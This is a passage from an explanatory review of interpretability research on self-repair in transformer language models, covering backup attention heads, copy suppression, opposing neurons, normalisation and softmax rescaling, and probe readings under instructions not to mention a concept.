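For larger primary sets, the sum runs over every group that contains $u$ and at least one primary. This matters when, for example, any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer. Removing any two of them does not hurt performance, so every pairwise interaction is zero, and only the three-way term shows the redundancy. In GPT-2 small, the higher terms added little, and a version that used only pairs found the backups almost as well, though it needed twice as many runs.

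### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. GradDrop, the best attribution method that used only the intact model, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting the earlier effect, gave 0.758. Taking the before-and-after difference with GradDrop gave 0.938, so the gain comes from comparing the two states and hardly depends on how one measures the effect.

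They also checked whether any equally severe damage would make the same heads act as backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

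The ranking is less impressive at the top, where a researcher would look first, than its AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top 20. The test also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build another reference set of five heads that attend to the right name and could copy it but contribute little. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation 0.444.

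The proof, however, covers only scores that evaluate each component separately. Other kinds of score identified the backup heads well using the intact model alone. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attended to the right name gave 0.96. The intact model therefore contains enough information to find these backups if one already knows which heads are the name movers or what they do.

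### Other circuits and models

Nobody has a list of known backup heads outside this one circuit, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to test the heads' scores. They removed a set of primary heads, froze one remaining head at its output from the intact run, and counted any further loss in performance as that head's repair. They did this in GPT-2 small for four primary sets, with three kinds of prompt for each, and compared each head's repair with its score on separate prompts.

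The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.20 for the name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the previous occurrence, but only 0.07 and 0.03 for the other two sets. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a particular head contributes much to the repair.

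They also tried eight other models, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four main induction heads and ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, then measured the damage on repeated random sequences. The chosen heads did more damage than ten random ones in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.70 across model families, but AtP\*, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.86. Most of the apparent advantage over random heads came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the factor for conditional co-ablation falls to 3.55. The measure also counts damage from heads that were already important before the induction heads were removed, so it can't show that the chosen heads are backups.

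### How much of the repair the backups carry

Gong and colleagues measured the hand-off directly in the name circuit. The table shows each group's direct contribution to the right name's lead before and after they zeroed the three name movers.

| Heads | Intact model (logits) | Name movers removed (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
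| Actual lead of the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The lead fell by only 0.28 logits, or 11%, although the heads that had supplied most of it were gone. Wang and colleagues' 5% came from more varied sentences and from replacing outputs with averages. The backups' contribution nearly tripled while the average length of their output vectors grew by only 15%, so longer vectors alone can't explain the increase. Their outputs must have turned towards the right name, or the final normalisation must have enlarged their effect, although the backups still stood out when the researchers held normalisation fixed.

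To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and froze the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. This is good causal evidence that the backups carry part of the repair, but the drop was only about half of the 1.11 logits by which their direct contribution had grown. Other heads may have responded to the freeze, and freezing a head's output doesn't undo any enlargement by the final normalisation.

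Group ablations show the same redundancy. Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead by 0.28 logits and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, but removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. Even then, about half of the original lead remained, so other heads can also support the right name.

A large loss after freezing a head doesn't by itself show that the head is a backup. Freezing the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest cost 1.36 logits, more than twice as much as freezing the known backups, although none of the eight was on Wang and colleagues' list. Adding heads to an incomplete circuit doesn't by itself identify backups either. Gong and colleagues took a version of the circuit without backups and measured how far its response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. Adding their eight top-scoring heads reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24 logits.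 Adding eight heads ranked only by their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, although just one of them was a known backup.

The contributions in the table also show that backup heads account for only about half of the recovery in their best-documented case. The backups added 1.11 logits, while the other 133 heads, which weren't labelled as backups, together moved by 1.17 in the same direction. These 133 include the two negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, both negative name movers opposed the right name less, and head 10.7 began to support it.

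## Components that normally oppose the output

When the two negative name movers oppose the correct name less, that name regains part of its lead even if no head copies it more strongly.

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. An early component adds $x$ to a token's logit, and a later component takes that signal as input and adds $-0.7x$. If $x$ is 2.0, the later component contributes −1.4, and the two together add 0.6. Zeroing the early component removes the later one's input, so its contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by 0.6, although the direct effect predicted a fall of 2.0. Self-repair is therefore 1.4 logits, or 70%, even though no component has switched on to compensate.

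This compensation occurs only if the opposition depends on the signal. If a third, still earlier component drove both of the others instead, ablating the one that adds 2.0 would leave the −1.4 in place, and the output would fall by the full 2.0. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when the opposing component responds to the one it opposes, and they call the loss of erasure after an ablation "anti-erasure". A large negative contribution in the intact model doesn't by itself show that an ablation will reduce it.

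Release is also limited in size. A component that contributes −1.4 logits to a token can restore at most 1.4 logits when its contribution goes to zero. Any contribution above zero is new support for the token.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". More generally, the head lowers a token's logit if earlier layers predict the token and it has already appeared in the text. This often prevents a mistaken repetition, such as another "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". In the sentence about Mary and John, however, the correct answer is a name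 that has already appeared, so the head lowers the correct answer's logit.

The head's weights fit this description. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream contained a prediction of a single token. In 95.7% of cases, the strongest match was an earlier copy of the predicted token.

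To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% the model was predicting most strongly, and then only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions from normal ($D_{\text{kept}}$) and how far removing the head's whole direct effect moved them ($D_{\text{removed}}$). Both are KL divergences, which measure the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over a large sample of web text.

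$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

This figure depends heavily on the method. When the researchers ran the same procedure on other heads in the last three layers, the two filters preserved more than half of the effect for many of them, although none scored as high as 10.7. Measured by the absolute change in the model's loss, the share for 10.7 was only 45%. In a stricter test, they recalculated the head's attention using only the predictions in the stream and the exact earlier tokens. This recovered 25%, or 61% after they added related words and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression is probably the head's main function, but it doesn't fully explain which tokens the head attends to and when.

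The researchers then ablated the name movers in the Mary-and-John task and measured how much each later component's contribution to the correct name's lead changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and backup heads also raised the lead. When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to that name more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads lower the logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

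The negative heads' response depends on more than the current prediction. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part that points towards the right name's logit and the part that doesn't. The part that doesn't contributed slightly more than the other to head 10.7's preference for attending to the right name. For most backup heads, removing the part that points towards the name made little difference. Self-repair therefore depends partly, and for the backup heads mostly, on information other than the predicted word.

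An ablation can also increase suppression. Head 11.10 comes after head 10.7 and performs the same function, so it suppresses a token less when 10.7 has already lowered it. When McDougall and colleagues ablated 10.7, head 11.10 often suppressed more. Ablating the name movers instead weakens 11.10's suppression. Both effects would occur if 11.10 responds to how strongly the model is predicting the token at that point in the network.

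McDougall and colleagues found similar copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 medium, and weaker ones in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Copy suppression therefore doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backup behaviour. It remains unclear why training produces these heads, but McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may curb overconfident predictions or correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

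Copy suppression also seems to matter when a prompt contradicts something a model has learned. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) reports that some heads favour the learned fact by suppressing copying in general, not just the copying of false statements. Strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts.

### Neurons whose opposition weakens

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same process in individual MLP neurons. They ablated head 11 of layer 10 in Pythia-160M, which feeds into the final MLP layer, and examined the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most for the ablation. On each of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit.

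A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in a late layer and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. However, they chose the top neuron separately for each token after seeing the result, and the largest of 11,008 changes tends to be big even if most are noise.

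Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons changed slightly, with effects that largely cancelled out. The combined effect of the strongest repairing neurons can therefore exceed the layer's total repair. The strongest repairing neurons also differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they checked. This is more consistent with many specialised neurons, each suppressing a different group of words, than with a general repair mechanism.

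### How much opposition there is

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) separately summed the positive and negative contributions to a predicted token's logit, treating each MLP neuron and each attention-head channel as a component. Across 18 models, the negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. In the 12-layer model that Oskin trained and studied most closely, they totaled twenty times the net, so a net contribution of 10 logits would consist of about +210 and −200.

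An ablation could release plenty of opposition, but most of it is spread thinly across many components. In Oskin's own model, 53 components supply 90% of the net total, while it takes 23,971 of the 46,080 components to reach 90% of the total when negative contributions count as positive. Oskin attributes most of the cancelling activity to components moving information between layers and keeping it organised in a shared stream.

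Oskin tested whether models have circuits dedicated to ruling out a token by comparing pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In each pair, the token predicted at one position was the losing candidate at the other. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still received a net upward push, and it lost because the winner received a larger one. Removing eight components that suppressed the loser made it win in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same would happen for any token.

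Oskin's result is compatible with the work on head 10.7. Oskin splits each head into channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 small, so removing eight components may leave most of a suppressing head intact. The pairs also weren't chosen for cases where a model is about to repeat a word. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every negative contribution is there to counteract the output.

Oskin also zeroed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, and the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. This is consistent with opposing components pushing less against the token after the removal, but backup components and the final normalisation could produce the same shortfall.

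### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues argue that components like these explain self-repair in general. They attribute compensation to a fixed response already present in the intact model. They test this by removing a signal gradually and checking whether the response changes gradually too.

In their task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. They took about 1,200 facts from an existing dataset and made a false version of each by swapping in another answer of the same kind. For each of the four models, they kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the output as the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one.

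The neurons and other small units to test were chosen from the weights alone, based on links to words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong" in any language. In each model, one or two of these neurons, called the core, contributed much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with their values on the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's margin.

They controlled the core's signal with the dose introduced earlier, $\lambda(v) = 2(m-v)/\Delta$. Here $v$ is the value they set a core neuron to, $m$ is the midpoint of that neuron's natural values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its natural value on the partner minus its natural value on the statement itself.

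Suppose that the neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. For the true statement, $m=4$ and $\Delta=-2$. Leaving the neuron at 5 is a dose of +1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 3 is a dose of −1. Setting it to zero gives

$$\lambda(0) = \frac{2(4-0)}{-2} = -4$$

This is far outside the natural range of −1 to +1. On the false statement, $\Delta$ is +2, so zeroing the neuron is a dose of +4. If lower values favour "false", zeroing the neuron therefore pushes towards "false" on both statements, which is wrong for the true statement and right for the false one.

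Replacing a core neuron with its average could also overshoot, with a dose as large as 5.1 on a single pair. Replacing it with its value from another statement in the same task has roughly even odds of leaving the neuron alone or swapping its signal, depending on whether the other statement is true or false.

With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component $r$ contributes. They replaced $r$'s activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had moved the core by the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the verdict margin disappeared. A positive result means that $r$ supports the right verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. This captures effects that pass through other components as well as the direct effect on the logits. Within the natural range, the results roughly followed a straight line:

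$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how the component's contribution changes with the core's signal, and "own" is its contribution at a dose of 0. True and false statements share a slope but have separate values of "own". Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. They call one with a positive slope a relay, because it passes on the core's signal.

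In Gemma-2-9B, for example, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.14 logits to the margin in the intact model, summed over the two statements in a pair. When the core's signal was fully swapped, it contributed +1.09. A straight line between those points has $\text{own} \approx -0.52$ and $\gamma \approx -1.61$.

Of the 68 components that responded reliably to the dose, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The fitted lines were typically off by about 9% of a component's full range of response at doses of +½ and −½, which the fits hadn't used. Separate values for true and false statements were essential in one case, Mistral-7B, where the fit without them had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −0.41, worse than predicting the average. Changes in the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that were checked.

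The weights also partly predict which components will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict the sign of the slope, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The match also predicts a component's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it may mostly identify components that matter to the verdict anyway.

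The largest reversals occurred well outside the natural range. The table gives five of the opposing neurons, with contributions again summed over both statements.

| Model and neuron | Intact (dose +1) | Full swap (dose −1) | Dose −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, suppresses "lie" | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, promotes "wrong" | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppresses "false" | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 |
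| Mistral-7B, promotes "false" | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 |
| Mistral-7B, suppresses "true" | −4.01 | −3.09 | +1.10 |

At full swap, the Qwen neuron and one of the Mistral neurons still opposed the correct verdict. Of the 12 components that opposed the correct verdict in the intact Gemma model, only two reliably supported it on both kinds of statement by a dose of −1, compared with ten by −3. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only between doses of −1 and +1, and found that responses level off at more extreme doses. Between −1 and +1, many of the opposing components still opposed the verdict, but less strongly.

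The main evidence comes from one task, measured at one token, on statements the models already judged correctly. Because the components were selected by vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

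### Recruitment or release

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-repair is "the passive release of a pre-existing coupling". The competing view is that some components are recruited, meaning they start to support an output when its usual source disappears. Both the word "backup" and the OR gate that Gong and colleagues used to model a dormant component suggest recruitment.

The straight lines are evidence against one version of recruitment, in which a component stays at its resting level until the signal is nearly gone and then switches on. But each point is an average over hundreds of statements, which weakens this evidence. If the threshold differed between statements, the component could switch on abruptly for each one and the average could still change smoothly.

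The lines can't rule out gradual recruitment. In Gong and colleagues' formula, a dormant backup contributes $(1-q)\,a\,w$, where $q$ is the strength of the primary signal. If $q$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, we can write it as a dose $\lambda$, and the contribution becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,a\,w = aw - aw\,\lambda$$

This is Ahmad and colleagues' law with $\text{own} = aw$ and $\gamma = -aw$. If $aw$ is positive, the backup contributes nothing in the intact model, adds more as the signal fades and has a negative slope, so it would qualify as a counterweight under their definition even though it never opposes the output.

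Telling the two apart requires knowing whether a component opposed the output before the ablation. The five neurons in the table did. The eight backup name movers, taken together, already supported the right name in the intact model, and supported it more once the name movers were removed. That gives the group a negative slope, but all of the increase is extra support. The negative slopes that Ahmad and colleagues find in seven heads of the same circuit therefore show that the heads contribute more as the signal weakens, but not that they had opposed the right name. Individual backup heads may differ from the group total.

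Rushing and Nanda's "iterative inference" hypothesis combines parts of both views. It proposes that many layers refine a rough draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to make the same refinement, and the earliest one to make it also signals that it is no longer needed. Ablating that head removes both the refinement and the signal, so a later head makes the refinement instead. On this account, the backup head was suppressed until the ablation, but its output then adds new support for the answer.

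Some evidence fits this hypothesis. The backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, so their copying isn't limited to cases where the name movers are blocked. They also begin copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read, although that experiment removes everything the layers in between have written, not just a possible "done" signal. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose direct effect fell in proportion to how much of its own output they added to its input. But they noticed informally that some common heads, including induction heads, didn't seem to be repaired, and they regard the hypothesis as speculative.

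Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. In McDougall and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small, weaker suppression by the negative heads accounted for 39% of the later components' response. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, it accounted for about a third of the total repair. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with almost no link to the signal in the intact model could still become active after an ablation, and their results don't rule this out.

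Removing opposition restores a logit just as effectively as adding support, but the difference matters more when judging the ablated component. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 2.0 logits, while ablating it lowers the output by only 0.6. If a later component had been subtracting 1.4 in response to that head, the head's net contribution to the intact model was only 0.6 logits, and the ablation measured this correctly. If a backup component instead began adding 1.4 after the ablation, the head had been contributing the full 2.0 to the intact model, and the ablation understated its role.

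## Increases caused by normalisation and softmax

After an ablation, backup heads write more support for an answer and counterweights write less opposition. A component's contribution can also grow even if its output doesn't change. Transformers divide by a total in their normalisation steps and in softmax, so removing one part of the total gives the remaining parts a larger share.

### Rescaling by normalisation

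LayerNorm takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm has the same form, but with $\mu$ set to zero and usually without $\beta$.

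Baroni and colleagues point out that the weights of neighbouring layers can absorb every step of normalisation except the division. The division is also the only step in which one component's write changes the size of another's.

In the earlier example, two components wrote vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles to each other, and removing the first increased the second's contribution by 25%.

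A real stream is the sum of many writes, so removing one head usually changes the stream's length much less. Suppose a head's write has length 3 in a stream of length 30. If the write is at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it makes normalisation enlarge everything else by only 0.5%. If it points the same way, the stream shrinks to 27 and everything else grows by 11% after normalisation. If it points the opposite way, the stream grows to 33 and everything else shrinks by 9%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that writes often point in similar directions, especially when a head strongly promotes the correct token, because other components are probably promoting it too.

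They work out the effect on the correct token's logit in the simplest case, where only the final normalisation comes after the ablated head. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $D$ is the direct effect removed, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit}-\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}D$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1.0, and ablating the head makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit and increases the amount removed from 1.0 to 1.02, so the logit falls by 0.82. If the head's direct effect were only 0.1, the logit would rise by about 0.1, even though the head was helpful and no other component had responded.

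Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The ablation method also affects the divisor. On the 2% of tokens where another head in that layer had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% when they substituted the head's average output and 100% when they substituted zeros. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

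### Estimates of normalisation's share

Three studies have estimated how much of the apparent compensation comes from normalisation, but their percentages refer to different quantities.

| Study | Intervention | Normalisation steps covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads | Final one | Restores about 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping or reversing a true-or-false signal | Final one | Explains at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution |
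| Gong and colleagues | Zeroing three name-mover heads | All | Accounts for about 19% of the growth in the backups' importance |

To get their figure, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs for each ablated head, then attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalisation. As with their other percentages, they used only tokens with large direct effects and capped each value. They call the result a rough indication, partly because normalisation often restores more than the head's whole direct effect.

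They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 2.0 logits, and later components and normalisation each restore 0.6, then normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to know whether rescaling could explain why neurons in their dose study stopped opposing the correct verdict. They divided the final divisor in the intact model by the divisor after the intervention to get a gain, $g$. If only the divisor had changed, a neuron that contributed $E$ before would contribute $gE$ afterwards, a change of $(g-1)E$.

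For example, one Qwen neuron contributed −2.86 logits to the correct verdict on true statements. At the most extreme dose, $g$ was 0.89, so rescaling alone would have changed the contribution by about +0.31. The actual change was +6.94, so rescaling explains 4.5% of it. This was the largest share in 12 comparisons across three models, with one neuron per model. In six of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't make a negative contribution positive, because $g$ is always positive.

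A gain of 0.89 means the stream had grown longer, because at extreme doses Ahmad and colleagues injected a larger signal than the one they replaced. Deleting a component usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling is a source of self-repair after deletion and say that deletion experiments must control for it. Their 4.5% therefore doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%.

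To control for rescaling, Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor at every normalisation step in the intact GPT-2 small and reused those values after removing the name movers. With the divisors fixed, the eight backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects. The AUC for identifying the backups with conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by this growth, also rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

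The improvement probably comes from eliminating false growth in other heads. If removing the name movers shrinks the divisors, the effects of all the remaining heads grow, whatever those heads do. Gong and colleagues' measure squares changes in the logits, so a 5% enlargement raises an effect's measured size by about 10%. A head with an effect of 0.50 would appear to grow by about 0.05 without taking on any new role. For comparison, the backups grew by an average of only 0.076. Freezing the divisors lowered average growth to 0.062 for the backups and from about zero to −0.030 for the other heads, which made the two groups easier to separate.

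Freezing every divisor removes the final rescaling and also the rescaling earlier in the network, which changes the inputs to later heads and MLPs and so can change their outputs. Some of the 19% that disappeared may therefore reflect real changes in the backups' outputs.

### Redistribution by softmax

Softmax turns a set of scores $a$ into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_j=\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

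Suppose an attention head gives three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Setting the first position's score to minus infinity before the softmax blocks that position and raises the other weights to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Both are 2.5 times as large as before, although the scores for those positions haven't changed. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax would leave the others at 0.3 and 0.1.

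Output probabilities must also add up to 1. If a sampler bans a token that had a probability of 0.6, every other token becomes 2.5 times as likely, including tokens related to the banned one, although the network's activations haven't changed.

Comparing the logits of two allowed tokens avoids this problem, because the ban doesn't change either logit. Normalisation still affects the comparison, because it rescales the difference between them. For example, a token that leads another by 2.0 logits gets 88% of their combined probability. Enlarging all the logits by 25% raises the lead to 2.5 and the share to 92%.

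Redistribution can also hide how much a head relies on particular positions. Suppose the first two positions in the attention example carry the same information, so each supplies a value of 1 and the third supplies 0. The head's output is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

| Blocked position | Head's output | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| First | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.90 |

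Blocking the positions separately causes falls of 0.15 and 0.04, together only about a fifth of the fall from blocking both. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. It is another OR gate, but here the redundancy is between positions that one head reads.

### Why gradients miss it, and a correction

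Attention self-repair also misleads methods that use gradients to estimate importance. Let $z$ be the logit of interest and $g_k$ the rate at which it changes with the attention weight on position $k$. Raising the score of position $j$ increases that position's weight but reduces all the others. Combining these effects gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

If the logit simply equals the head's output in the example, then $g$ is 1, 1 and 0 for the three positions. The gradient for the first position's score is

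$$0.6\times\big[0.3\times(1-1)+0.1\times(1-0)\big]=0.06$$

If the weights were 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the gradient would be only 0.006, even though the head would depend almost entirely on the first two positions. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient approaches zero as the positions with similar contributions take up nearly all the attention. Calculating each position's exact effect wouldn't solve the problem, because blocking either one alone changes very little.

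Their correction changes how they calculate the gradient but not the model's predictions. When working backwards through the softmax, they recompute the weights with every score divided by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. For example, 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 become roughly 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07. The difference between the informative positions and the third one then counts for more in the sum, so the gradient increases. They aim to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

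The full method, GIM, makes two other changes to the gradient calculation. It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, so that rescaling doesn't make components appear less important. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the ordinary gradient would count that input's effect twice.

Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. They searched the most important 1% of attention weights for groups of positions with nearly equal contributions, so the counts do not measure how much these cases add to self-repair overall. In these cases, blocking the two highest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each one separately, and the corrected gradients matched the joint effect better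 than ordinary gradients did.

On a circuit-finding benchmark covering four models, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure where higher is better, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other methods tested on every task. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts the output, GIM did about as well as an existing method.

The softmax correction may have contributed little to these results. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn and tested how well the method identified the input words behind a prediction. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes-or-no questions, the score was 0.72 with or without the softmax correction. It fell to 0.49 without the fixed divisor and 0.47 without the halving. The softmax correction mattered more in some other tests, such as hate-speech detection with a Qwen model of similar size, where removing it lowered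 the score from 0.63 to 0.50.

The correction can also overstate a component's importance. Edin and colleagues assume that any change earlier in the network affects all the interacting attention scores, but they acknowledge that this may be false. If a component influences only one of two redundant positions, its small individual effect is the correct measure of its importance.

### Whether rescaling counts as compensation

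Rescaling compensates for a loss in the output. If a logit falls by 0.82 instead of the 1.0 expected from the direct effect, the smaller drop affects the text the model produces in the same way, whatever caused it.

However, rescaling alone is poor evidence of a backup because it enlarges every remaining contribution, including support for wrong answers. It can increase a lead that survives the ablation, but it can't recover information that only the ablated component supplied. For example, if that component provided the right name's entire lead, removing it leaves a lead of zero, which a 25% enlargement doesn't change.

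Comparing a component's output in the two runs, before the final normalisation rescales it, shows whether the component has changed its contribution. If the output is the same, any growth in its direct effect comes from rescaling. Rescaling does not explain most of the growth in GPT-2 small's backups, because most of it remained when Gong and colleagues froze normalisation.

Softmax redistribution is more like a backup because it can preserve the head's output, but only if another position carries similar information. The same head is still doing the same calculation on the remaining positions, so a rise in attention to one of them doesn't show that another head has taken over.

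Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but concluded that the part due to normalisation is probably a side effect of ablations changing the length of the stream. GPT-2 models can work without this rescaling. Baroni and colleagues removed the models' normalisation layers one at a time, replacing each varying divisor with a fixed average and training the models a little more after each removal. The resulting GPT-2 XL's prediction loss on held-out web text was only about 0.03 higher than that of a version that kept normalisation and received the same amount of extra training. Ablating heads in one of these modified models would show how much self-repair remains without rescaling by normalisation, although the extra training may have changed the heads as well.

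## What an instruction not to mention a concept does inside the model

The increases in activity described so far all came from changes made inside the network, whereas an instruction such as "do not mention white bears" changes only the text the network reads. The idea that such an instruction could backfire comes from a psychology experiment that Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1987. They asked some people to suppress thoughts of a white bear and others to express them freely. As *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect* recounts, the thought later returned more strongly in the people who had suppressed it. In 1994 Wegner proposed that suppression combines an active search for distractions with an automatic check for the unwanted thought, and that the thought resurfaces if something interrupts the search.

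Both groups knew the experiment was about white bears, so having the idea in mind can't by itself explain the difference between them. A language model would show a comparable effect if banning a concept left a stronger trace than naming it or asking the model to think about it. Several studies instead compare a ban with a prompt that never names the concept, which is a much easier test to pass.

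### Probe readings under a ban

Ramnauth and Scassellati covered 17 kinds of concept, including weapons, religion, fraud and self-harm. They wrote 136 prompts that set a scene and gave each one five versions:

| Condition | Text after "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Concept absent | None |
| Direct mention | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Direct ban | "Do not mention white bear." |
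| Indirect ban | A ban on alluding to a large white arctic mammal |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

For every concept and layer, they trained a probe to distinguish sentences about the concept from similar sentences without it, such as "The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline." They then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations in each condition. A reading near 1 means the probe detects the concept. They tried three ways of choosing the token positions, and the table shows the layer where the direct ban raised each reading most.

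| Positions read | Layer | Absent | Direct ban | Indirect ban | Direct mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Tokens tied to the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

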